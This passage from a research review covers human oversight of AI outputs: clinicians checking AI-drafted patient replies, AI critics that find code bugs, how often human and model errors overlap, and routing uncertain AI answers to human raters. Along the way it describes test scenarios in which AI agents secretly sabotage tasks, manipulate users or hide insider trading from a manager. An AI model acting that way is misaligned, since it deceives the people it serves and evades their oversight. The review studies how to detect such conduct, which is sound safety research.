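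Long runs of sound text can also make reviewers less alert. Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened to the physicians in their study, who mostly reviewed drafts with no serious error. If so, physicians may catch an even smaller share of errors in practice when faulty drafts are rarer than the experiment's 4 in 18. The study did not vary the error rate to test this, and it could not separate loss of attention from fatigue or trust in the system. Afterward, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had sent at least one reply containing an error.

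Health systems adopt drafting tools largely to save time, which leaves little room for careful verification. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In one, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. Another found no change in reading or writing time, though physicians reported a lighter workload. Checking matters because in a third study, on hypothetical messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

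More recent work has also found limited time savings. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, which found that correcting a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that received no response, which gave staff more text to review. Checking every draft thoroughly could easily use up the time the tool was meant to save, so physicians have a strong temptation to skim.

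### An AI critic against paid programmers

Experts can still miss errors when given extra time. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared programmers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example, with critics, which are language models that read a question and an answer and comment on what is wrong.

Confidence signals such as token probabilities, agreement between samples and probe scores come from the model that produced the answer, and they measure something about how it did so. A critic sees only the finished text, much as a human reviewer does. It can therefore flag an answer that the first model gave with complete confidence, or pass one that the first model nearly didn't choose. Unlike a confidence score, its comments also show a person where to look.

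Judge models, which give a verdict or score without necessarily explaining it, also differ from confidence signals. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, using open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The confidence signal was token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. It predicted errors with an AUC of 0.73 in biology but only 0.55 in mathematics. A judge model's estimates were about as good as random guesses. Results for critics or judges therefore can't replace a comparison between people and confidence signals.

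McAleese and colleagues, then at OpenAI, paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record each one. The researchers asked for bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts, which made the test harder for the critics. Other programmers from the same pool then reviewed the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and consult manuals.

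ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI had trained for the task, reviewed the same code as the programmers. Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the programmers did. The researchers attribute this mainly to three causes, in order of importance: the programmers made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to find. Even a programmer with years of experience can be close to a lay reader when a bug depends on an unfamiliar library.

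Some of the critics' advantage came from flagging problems more readily. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the bug, but also more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints. The programmers' critiques contained far fewer of both than the critics' did. The study did not compare hit rates at an equal rate of false complaints. All the code in the main tests had a known bug, so the results also don't show how often a critic would flag problems in correct code.

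Programmers working with CriticGPT wrote critiques that were much more comprehensive than those of unaided programmers. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The programmers started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, delete or rewrite them and add their own. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The researchers could adjust CriticGPT to write longer or shorter critiques, much like moving a threshold, but no setting matched the combination of coverage and accuracy that programmers and CriticGPT achieved together.

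A further test used answers from real ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When a critic found a problem in one of these answers, a second reviewer who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and the critiques may have swayed the reviewers. Still, the first reviewers evidently missed a fair number of serious problems.

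These results are now mainly of historical interest because the programs were short and the models date from 2024. AI systems have since become far better at programming, so a current critic would probably have a larger lead on the same test.

### Judging research proposals

Experts still seem to have an advantage when no one can test an answer by running it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers rated each set individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

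The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of them, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 was barely better than chance. Nearly all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests evidently did not translate to this task.

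Accuracy depended on the type of comparison. Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one addresses it.

The researchers' 77% should be read with care because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which a researcher had felt strongly confident and had given the two proposals clearly different scores. Before discussion and filtering, agreement was 53%, little better than chance. Discussion and the strong-confidence requirement together raised it to 68%, and requiring a large difference in scores raised it further. Some early disagreements arose because a researcher had read a proposal too quickly and misunderstood it, which a short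 conversation could fix. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that each proposal received about ten minutes of reading and discussion, and argued that both the researchers and the models had too few resources to reach a considered opinion.

*TASTE* also measures agreement with experts, and there is no independent record of which proposals would have succeeded. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests a related task where results can be measured. Models and 24 human experts designed successive experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate model wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computation as the best expert attempt to reach the same score. This is compatible with the models' poor showing on *TASTE*, because designing experiments and learning from their results is a different skill from judging a written plan. But the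 two findings leave open how much of that poor showing reflects bad judgment and how much reflects preferences that differ from the researchers'.

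## Do people and automated signals miss the same errors?

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 100 were wrong and the detector caught 60 of them. Suppose a reader also catches 60. If both catch the same 60, the second check finds no more errors. If their misses are independent, they catch 84 between them, and if they never miss the same answer, they catch all 100. The hit rates are the same in each case, so the value of combining the two checks depends on how much their misses overlap as well as on their accuracy.

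Most studies of overlapping errors give people and a model the same questions and count how often each is right when the other is wrong. This shows which of the model's errors people could have corrected, but not which ones they would have flagged.

### The overlap table and the limit on routing

Each question has one of four outcomes:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Both right | Only AI right |
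| AI wrong | Only human right | Both wrong |

Routing uses one of the two answers for each question. A perfect router would choose a right answer whenever either source had one, so it would fail only where both were wrong:

Ceiling = AI accuracy + share of questions where only the human is right

The ceiling on routing accuracy also equals human accuracy plus the share of cases where only the AI is right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* shows that routing can therefore beat the better source by at most the share of cases only people get right or the share only the AI gets right, whichever is smaller. If the AI is right in every case where people are, routing can't improve on the AI alone.

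If human and AI errors were independent, the share where only the human is right would be human accuracy times the AI's error rate. But some questions are hard for both, which makes the share smaller:

Only human right = (human accuracy × AI error rate) − excess joint error

Excess joint error is the share of questions that the human and the automated signal both get wrong, minus the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose each is right 70% of the time. With independent errors, only the human would be right on 21% of questions, and at least one of the two would be right on 91%, which is the ceiling for any method that chooses between their answers. An excess joint error of 10 percentage points lowers that ceiling to 81%.

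Researchers often report overlap as a correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when two equally accurate sources fail on exactly the same questions:

Error correlation = excess joint error ÷ √(a(1 − a) × h(1 − h))

Here a is the AI's accuracy and h the human's. In the example, the correlation is 0.10 ÷ 0.21, or 0.48.

### When a person adds more than a second machine

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when a person and a machine make a better pair than two people or two machines. This is a more demanding test than beating one person and one machine. Their task was to classify noisy pictures of animals and objects. In their model, each judge gives every possible label a hidden score. A judge's ability, a, is how far the right label's score tends to exceed the others, relative to the noise in the scores. The correlation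 between two judges' scores is ρ. A pair's accuracy rises with a quantity r:

Two people or two machines: r = a × √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ))

A person and a machine: r = √((a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ × a_H × a_M) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

A mixed pair of one person and one machine is best when its r is higher than that of two people or two machines. In the picture data, the correlation was about 0.4 between people and machines, about 0.7 between people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between machines. If every judge has an ability of 1, a correlation of 0.4 gives the mixed pair an r of 1.20, and a correlation of 0.7 gives the other two pairs an r of 1.08.

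A gap in ability can remove this advantage. With the same correlations, the mixed pair falls behind two machines once the person's ability drops below about 79% of the machine's. If the correlation between person and machine were 0.6, the limit would be about 94%. (Higher correlation can help when abilities are very unequal, because the weaker judge's scores then help to cancel noise in the stronger judge's.)

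Later theoretical work also found that overlap limits how much people and AI can gain from each other. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that an AI is less useful to a person who has some of the same information, even if that person is perfectly rational. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that, on several forecasting benchmarks, current models do not naturally meet the conditions for a gain from combining them with people. Prompts meant to make the models' errors differ from people's had limited success.

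### People and GPT-5-mini on the same questions

Xu and colleagues tested how much routing could help on 1,886 items from nine sources, covering factual questions, reasoning puzzles, expert-level science, long stories and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. For each item, they used GPT-5-mini's most common answer across 20 attempts and the majority answer from three to five of the 420 lay participants.

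Even on the deception tasks, participants read a transcript and said whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously, rather than judging GPT-5-mini's answers. They could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone. This may have led them to share some of the model's errors.

The researchers dropped one set of factual questions because the model got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 items to set up the routing rules and tested the rules on the other 952. On these test items, the model was right 68.9% of the time and people were right 49.9% of the time, but people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items. The paper doesn't state which items the 8.9% covers, but its counts for individual tasks fit the 952 test items and are too low for the full 1,586. Routing each item to either the model or people could therefore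 reach at most 77.8% accuracy (68.9% + 8.9%).

The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four items. They kept the model's answer on the vast majority of items. The gain could easily be due to chance, since the study had only about a 5% probability of detecting an effect that small. The researchers also chose the best of several rules using the test results, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

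#### Confidence on the deception tasks

Routing needs a signal that shows where the model is likely to be wrong. On 306 deception transcripts, Xu and colleagues tested 39 confidence measures based on the model's stated confidence, agreement among its answers, or both. The best had an AUC of 0.523, barely above chance. On 191 items from all the tasks, chosen because the model was unsure of them, the best measure reached 0.809, though this may partly reflect which tasks are hard rather than which answers are wrong.

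The result for deception may be partly an artifact of how the researchers labelled the transcripts. Most of the model's errors came from SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent does an ordinary job while secretly pursuing a harmful goal. The researchers counted a transcript as deceptive only if the agent achieved the harmful goal, so a model that confidently and correctly called a failed attempt suspicious would have been marked wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which reused the dataset, describes a transcript that appears to have this problem. It is unknown how many others do.

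#### Showing people the model's answers

Other participants saw the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on items where the model was least confident. The test portion had 122 such items.

| | Human accuracy unaided | With two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's own answer wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The gain in accuracy was statistically significant where the model was right (p = 0.006). Accuracy also rose slightly where the model was wrong, perhaps because its second suggestion was sometimes right, but that gain was not significant (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as over-reliance, and participants adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong. But the two gains have overlapping margins of error, so the data do not firmly establish that they differ.

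The follow-up study gives clearer evidence that seeing a model's answers makes people repeat its errors. Participants saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and without the model's confidence. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's majority answer was correct 36.7% of the time without the candidates and 20.6% with them. Unlike Xu and colleagues, the researchers gave this help on all questions, including those where the model was confidently wrong. They had no record of assigning participants at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

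Xu and colleagues also had the model split items into smaller questions and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy on factual questions from 45% for unaided people to 55%, though on only 20 items. On the 17 deception items, every answer from this method was wrong. In one case, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link, and the model wrote ten questions about gardening but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

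### Which errors each side caught

People were less accurate than GPT-5-mini on every task except Hidden Agenda, where an AI tutor may be trying to manipulate a user. The errors on three tasks followed recognizable patterns:

| Task | People's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Where only people were right | Where only the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual search | 69.4% | 86.7% | Direct look-ups, such as the oldest film Catherine Deneuve produced | Chains of facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born |
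| Hidden Agenda | 83.3% | 81.7% | Social manipulation, such as coaxing out a researcher's email address | Technical threats, such as suspicious links posing as learning material |
| SHADE-Arena | 42.2% | 57.8% | Familiar kinds of fraud, such as social media manipulation | Sabotage hidden in routine work, such as wrong allocation amounts |

On the other tasks, people tended to succeed when familiar knowledge or intuition was enough. The model did better at finding details in long texts, doing heavy calculations and recalling obscure facts.

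These patterns rest on few cases. People alone were right on 12 of the factual search items, and on 5 to 14 items in each of the tasks outside the table. Xu and colleagues also identified the patterns after seeing the results.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested whether these patterns held up elsewhere. GPT-5.4-mini read each question and used instructions describing the patterns to decide whether a person or the AI should answer it. Across eight datasets, accuracy was about one percentage point lower than with the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model also applied the instructions inconsistently. Adding worked examples to the prompt changed its choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles.

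### How much of the ceiling is luck?

The follow-up covered 3,957 items and 416 participants, with tasks drawn mostly from AI safety. It used larger models than GPT-5-mini, and people came much closer to matching them. The table compares the two studies, using people's majority answer in both. The remaining cells and the correlations follow from the published figures.

| | GPT-5-mini, Xu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, follow-up |
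|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Human accuracy | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Both right | 41.0% | 49.8% |
| Only AI right | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Only people right | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.2% | 22.0% |
| Ceiling | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Error correlation | 0.29 | 0.39 |

Errors overlapped less in Xu and colleagues' data, but there was less to gain from routing because the people were much less accurate.

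A high ceiling can also come from guessing. On yes-or-no questions, someone who flips a coin is right on half of the model's errors. For a model that is right 65.3% of the time, coin flips would produce a ceiling of about 83%, higher than the 78.0% in the follow-up. No router could reach it, because nothing about a question shows which way the coin will land. (The follow-up has many two-option questions, but not all of its items are of this kind.)

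Xu and colleagues describe the 60% disagreement between people and the model on SHADE-Arena as a great opportunity for complementarity. That figure and the two accuracies imply that people were right on about 14 of the model's 27 errors. On average, coin flips would have got 13 or 14 of them right and beaten the people's overall accuracy of 42.2%.

The follow-up found some one-sided patterns that chance can't explain, which are a more convincing sign of complementary skill. One task asked whether a household robot should carry out or refuse an instruction. On instructions that spelled out objects and actions, people refused 63 that Sonnet accepted, and they were right on 48. Another task asked whether an AI trading agent had deceived its manager about using inside information. When Sonnet said it had and people said it hadn't, people were right in 31 of 35 cases. Sonnet was too permissive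 with the robot but too suspicious of the trading agent.

### Do models resemble one another more than they resemble people?

A second model is a much cheaper check than a person, but its errors may overlap more with those of the first. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 0.41 between those of people and models. Perfect routing between the two models would reach 74.9% accuracy, while perfect routing between people and one model would reach 78.1% or 79.1%, depending on the model. People were less accurate overall than Sonnet or Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

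This is compatible with the earlier finding that one model rarely repeats another's self-consistent errors. That study counted errors that the second model also made consistently, while these correlations include any question both models get wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

Images show a similar pattern. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) used 200 real photographs and 1,200 synthetic ones to test whether people and models could recognize AI-generated photographs of the kind people submit as evidence in consumer and insurance disputes. The 136 lay participants judged 64.8% of the images correctly. Four models never mistook a real photograph for a synthetic one but missed most of the synthetic images from the better generators. They caught an average of 5.9% of the images from Gemini 3 Pro, while people caught 48.5%.

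Correctness correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between models, but at 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models. Most people were right and most models wrong on 18.8% of images. The reverse was true on 10.4%, and both majorities were wrong on 15.2%. The written reasons suggest why the two groups differed. For example, one synthetic image showed burnt toast plated beside fresh diced tomatoes. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way, while all four models judged it real because the lighting and textures looked natural.

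The gap in correlations probably overstates how differently people and models classify the images. All four models rarely labeled an image synthetic, so they all classified the real photographs correctly and often missed the same synthetic ones. A lower threshold might have made their answers less alike. Noise also lowers the human correlations, because each image had fewer than three usable judgments on average. Even so, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that human decisions tend to correlate more with one another than with machine decisions. Adding more people therefore has a similar drawback to adding more models.

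### Do people catch the errors that signals miss?

When a person is right and a model is wrong, the person's judgment adds nothing to an automated signal that already marked the model's answer as doubtful. Testing whether people catch errors that the signal misses requires human judgments and signal scores for the same individual answers. The 2024 experiments on readers of explanations collected both, but the AUCs alone don't show whether readers and the model's confidence missed the same errors. Few published studies seem to compare the two answer by answer, and the two described here had people answer questions rather than flag given answers.

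Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, compared neuroscience experts with a signal based on token probabilities. Each of 100 items paired the summary of a real study with a version in which GPT-4 had changed the results. The experts chose the version they thought was real. Three Llama 2 models were counted as choosing the version with lower perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is given the model's token probabilities. The difference in perplexity between the two versions served as the model's confidence.

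The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but the models' difficulties were more similar to each other's than to the experts'. Adding an expert's judgment improved every combination of models. When the researchers ignored each side's confidence, however, teams with a person no longer clearly did better than models alone. The researchers chose items and models for which the accuracy gap was small, because experts might have had little to add to a much stronger model.

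The data from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* allow a rough comparison between people and Sonnet's stated confidence. If every disagreement between the people's majority and Sonnet counts as a flag, people caught at least 37% of Sonnet's errors with a false alarm rate of about 24%. With the same bell-curve assumption as before, this implies an AUC of at least 0.60, a lower bound because the majority and Sonnet can also disagree when both are wrong. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 on a subset of the same questions, so it was probably the better detector overall.

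People nevertheless caught many errors that self-consistency missed. The researchers measured agreement among five samples from a model and among three people, then used the answer from whichever group agreed more. With Gemini, this rule used only 86 of the 418 correct human answers that could have replaced a wrong one. On unsafe instructions to the household robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases where the people were right, and Gemini did so in 18. Sampling cannot detect errors that a model repeats every time, so people and the signal missed different errors here.

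Signals trained on a model's own answers may cover part of this gap. The researchers trained a confidence estimator for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that gave the same answer five times on 62% of SHADE-Arena items. On that task, self-consistency had an AUC of 0.560 and the trained estimator had an AUC of 0.665. In a separate routing test on unsafe robot instructions, the system used the estimator to select 59 of 63 available human corrections. But it chose the human answer on 96% of all robot questions, so the estimator had mostly learned to favor human answers on that task rather than to recognize individual errors.

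Disagreement among a model's sampled answers did not reliably show which questions people would answer better. When at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, only people were right on 33 questions about cultural knowledge, and only Sonnet was right on 17. On reasoning puzzles with the same level of disagreement, only Sonnet was right on 17, and only people were right on 11.

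## Does sending only the doubtful answers to people beat either source alone?

Sending only the doubtful answers to people can be more accurate than using people alone or an automated rater alone, but the gains so far are small. In the clearest test on a chatbot's own answers, it raised accuracy from 87.7% for the automated rater alone to 89.3%. The best rules that Xu and colleagues tried gained only 0.4 percentage points.

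### The routing rule

The simplest routing rule has a single confidence threshold, and its accuracy follows from a short formula:

Routed accuracy = AI accuracy + share sent to people × (human accuracy on those items − AI accuracy on those items)

People can be much less accurate than the AI on average and still help, because only their accuracy on the answers sent to them matters. If they are less accurate than the AI on those answers, routing lowers overall accuracy, even when the confidence signal is very good at finding the AI's errors.

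Two bodies of theory lie behind this rule. In selective prediction, a model can decline to answer at a fixed cost, so it should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is higher than that cost. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces this work back to a 1970 paper by Chow. Learning to defer, the subject of *Predict Responsibly* (2017), replaces the fixed cost with the expected performance of the person who would take over. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give the best possible rule when all errors are equally bad:

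Ask the person if P(person is right | x) > P(AI is right | x)

Here x is everything the system can observe about the item. Suppose a model is 55% sure of its answers to two questions, one about local slang and one about organic chemistry. People would get the slang question right 80% of the time and the chemistry question right 30% of the time. A confidence threshold of 60% sends both questions to people, while the deferral rule sends only the slang question.

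*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) explains that developers can train a model and its deferral rule together or add the rule to a finished model. The second approach suits anyone using a commercial language model. A running deferral system collects human verdicts only on the items it sends to people, so the operator might not notice if the model's confident answers became less accurate, unless people also checked a sample of them.

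Nalisnick and colleagues also show that routing has a limit when people know things the system cannot observe. For example, an AI might be right on 70% of questions of a certain type, while a person is right on 95% of the half they happen to know about and 35% of the rest. The person averages 65%, so a router that cannot detect which questions the person knows about always keeps the AI's answer and scores 70%. A router that could detect this would send only those questions to the person and score 82.5%.

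For such cases, they suggest combining the two verdicts instead of choosing between them. Combining human and AI verdicts worked well in medicine, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, but it requires a human judgment on every case, which routing is largely meant to avoid.

### An AI fact-checker with human backup

Jain and colleagues tested routing on 1,918 sentences from responses that Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

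The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and kept the runs that passed a format check, about 33 on average. The most common verdict among those runs became the rater's final verdict, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence signal. This is self-consistency, but it measures the rater's confidence in its verdict, not Gemini's confidence in the original sentence.

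The human raters were 475 people recruited online. They could search the web but did not see the AI's work. Their individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same group, which is still below the AI's 87.7%.)

The researchers sent people every sentence on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The figures for the other sentences can be calculated from the published ones.

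| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | People right (majority vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | About 82% |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on the 280 doubtful sentences, judging about 200 correctly compared with about 169 for the AI. These sentences make up 14.6% of the total, so sending them to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, a statistically significant improvement over the AI alone (p = 0.012).

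The threshold flagged about 111 of the AI's 236 wrong verdicts and 169 of its 1,682 correct ones. That is a hit rate of 47% and a false alarm rate of 10%, which implies an AUC of about 0.80 under the same bell-curve assumption. The other 125 errors were on sentences where the AI was confident, so no one checked them. Even perfect human raters could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

The gain also took about 60 hours of rating, or two hours for each additional correct verdict. The 280 sentences received an average of 5.5 ratings each, about 1,500 in total. Using one rater per sentence would take much less time but be less accurate. In a second group of raters, individuals without AI help were right on 67.3% of the doubtful sentences, which would have produced a gain of only 1.0 point.

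Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result. This probably exaggerates the gain only slightly, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. But no one has tested the 0.62 threshold on new sentences.

### What should people see when they check a doubtful answer?

Seeing the AI rater's searches and reasoning might help the people who take over from it, but it might also mislead them, because the AI is often wrong on the sentences it passes on. In a second wave, the researchers compared ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table compares each of the nine with the unaided group on the 280 doubtful sentences. "Better" and "worse" mean statistically significant differences.

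| Shown to raters | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | Better | No clear change |
| Reasoning, confidence or both, without a verdict (two groups) | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | Better | Worse |
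| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Three groups did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, which Jain and colleagues count as over-reliance. All three saw the AI's overall verdict, supported by either a confidence score or its reasoning. Warnings that the output could be misleading did not prevent this.

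Showing raters evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised their accuracy across all the doubtful sentences. These raters saw web pages and word-for-word quotations, but not the conclusions the AI drew from them. The quotations may have been useful even where the AI was wrong.

Raters who saw only a verdict, or only reasoning or confidence, did better when the AI was right. Their accuracy fell when it was wrong, but not by a statistically significant amount. The researchers describe evidence as the only format that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, but these results make the contrast with those other formats less sharp.

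As with the radiologists, the raters' accuracy in the two cases translates into a hit rate and a false alarm rate.

| Shown to raters | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Overall accuracy | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.5% | 28.7% | 67.3% | 0.73 |
| Search results and evidence | 64.0% | 20.7% | 73.3% | 0.80 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | About 45% | 14% | 69.8% | 0.75 |

(The 45% follows from the other published figures.) Showing raters the AI's verdicts and reasoning mostly made them agree with it more, whether or not it was right, while showing them only the evidence helped them tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

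Seeing the two opposing outputs did not help raters. Their accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of any group, though not significantly below that of the unaided group. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. Every form of assistance also made raters slower.

The researchers offered other raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Unaided raters caught 67.1% of the AI's errors with the bonus, compared with 61.4% without it. Among raters offered the bonus, seeing evidence no longer gave a clear advantage over working unaided (72.4% compared with 68.9%, p = 0.348).

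#### The 91.3% result

The second wave had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so the researchers collected more from people who saw the search results and evidence. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. Combining those votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the doubtful sentences went to unaided people.

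Practice may explain part of those two points. The 89.3% figure came from first-wave ratings, while the evidence-assisted raters could include anyone who had taken part in the earlier experiments. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that experience may have contributed to the high score.

A third wave of experiments makes this more likely. By then, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the doubtful sentences, unaided individuals were right 74.1% of the time, almost the same as the 75.1% for individuals who had evidence in the previous round.

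| Third wave, majority vote | Routed accuracy |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a measurable difference. Showing the full output with confidence reduced individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Routing still worked, since all four totals were above the AI's 87.7%. The study therefore supports routing more strongly than it supports any particular form of help. An operator using AI assistance would need to test it again as the raters gain experience.

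### A second test, with one person per statement

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also studied fact-checking, but with a different signal and single raters instead of votes. Their statements came from a database built from Wikipedia, and about 65% were true. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. They compared the token probabilities it gave to "true" and "false", then adjusted the result to be well calibrated.

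In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. They saw the AI's probability that each statement was true, could search the web and earned money for accuracy. The researchers used the results to estimate V(x), the chance that a person is right after seeing an AI probability of x. The AI's own verdict is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At x = 50%, the AI's verdict was no better than a coin flip, while people were right 62% of the time.

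People did better than the AI alone when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. So the estimated best policy was to ask people about cases within the range and accept the AI's verdict on the rest. With this method, V(x) predicts how other policies will perform without a new experiment for each one.

The researchers then tested five policies on new participants, who judged 40 statements each.

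| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI help | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything (no participants needed) | 73.3% |
| Routing, without showing the AI's probability | 74.7% |
| Routing, showing the AI's probability | 74.9% |

Routing beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, the same gain as in the first wave of Jain and colleagues' study. Here the system sent nearly half of the statements to people, who were only about 3 or 4 points more accurate than the AI on them. In that first wave, it sent people 14.6% of the sentences, and they were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on those.

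Showing people the AI's probability improved routing by only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. People received only the statements on which the AI was unsure, so its probability gave them little information. A program that combined each person's stated probability with the AI's would have reached 75.3%, so simple routing already captured most of the benefit of having both.

#### Routing with a newer model

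The August 2026 revision of the June 2025 paper by Agarwal and colleagues keeps the same experimental conclusions and adds an estimate of what would happen with a much better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements when it could search the web. For the new estimate, the researchers combined the model's stated probabilities with their earlier estimate of V(x).

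| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Predicted gain from routing | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

People would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but they would be only about 3 percentage points more accurate than the AI on these. Most of these statements fall near the edges of the 33–69% range, where people and the AI are about equally accurate.

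This is a prediction, because no one judged statements alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. It assumes that a person who sees a probability of 60% performs the same whichever model produced it. That may overestimate how well people would do, since statements that still get uncertain probabilities from a strong model with web access are probably harder for people too.

Errors in the database also make such a small gain hard to interpret. The researchers checked 20 of the statements where the model disagreed with the official label and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share held for all disagreements, about 8% of the labels would be doubtful, and the model's true error rate would be closer to 5% than to 14%.

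The prediction also doesn't show that routing stops working once an AI rater reaches about 86% accuracy. The AI rater in the other study was slightly more accurate than that, but its low-confidence verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time, and a vote among several people could improve on them considerably.

### Do people rely on AI too much or too little?

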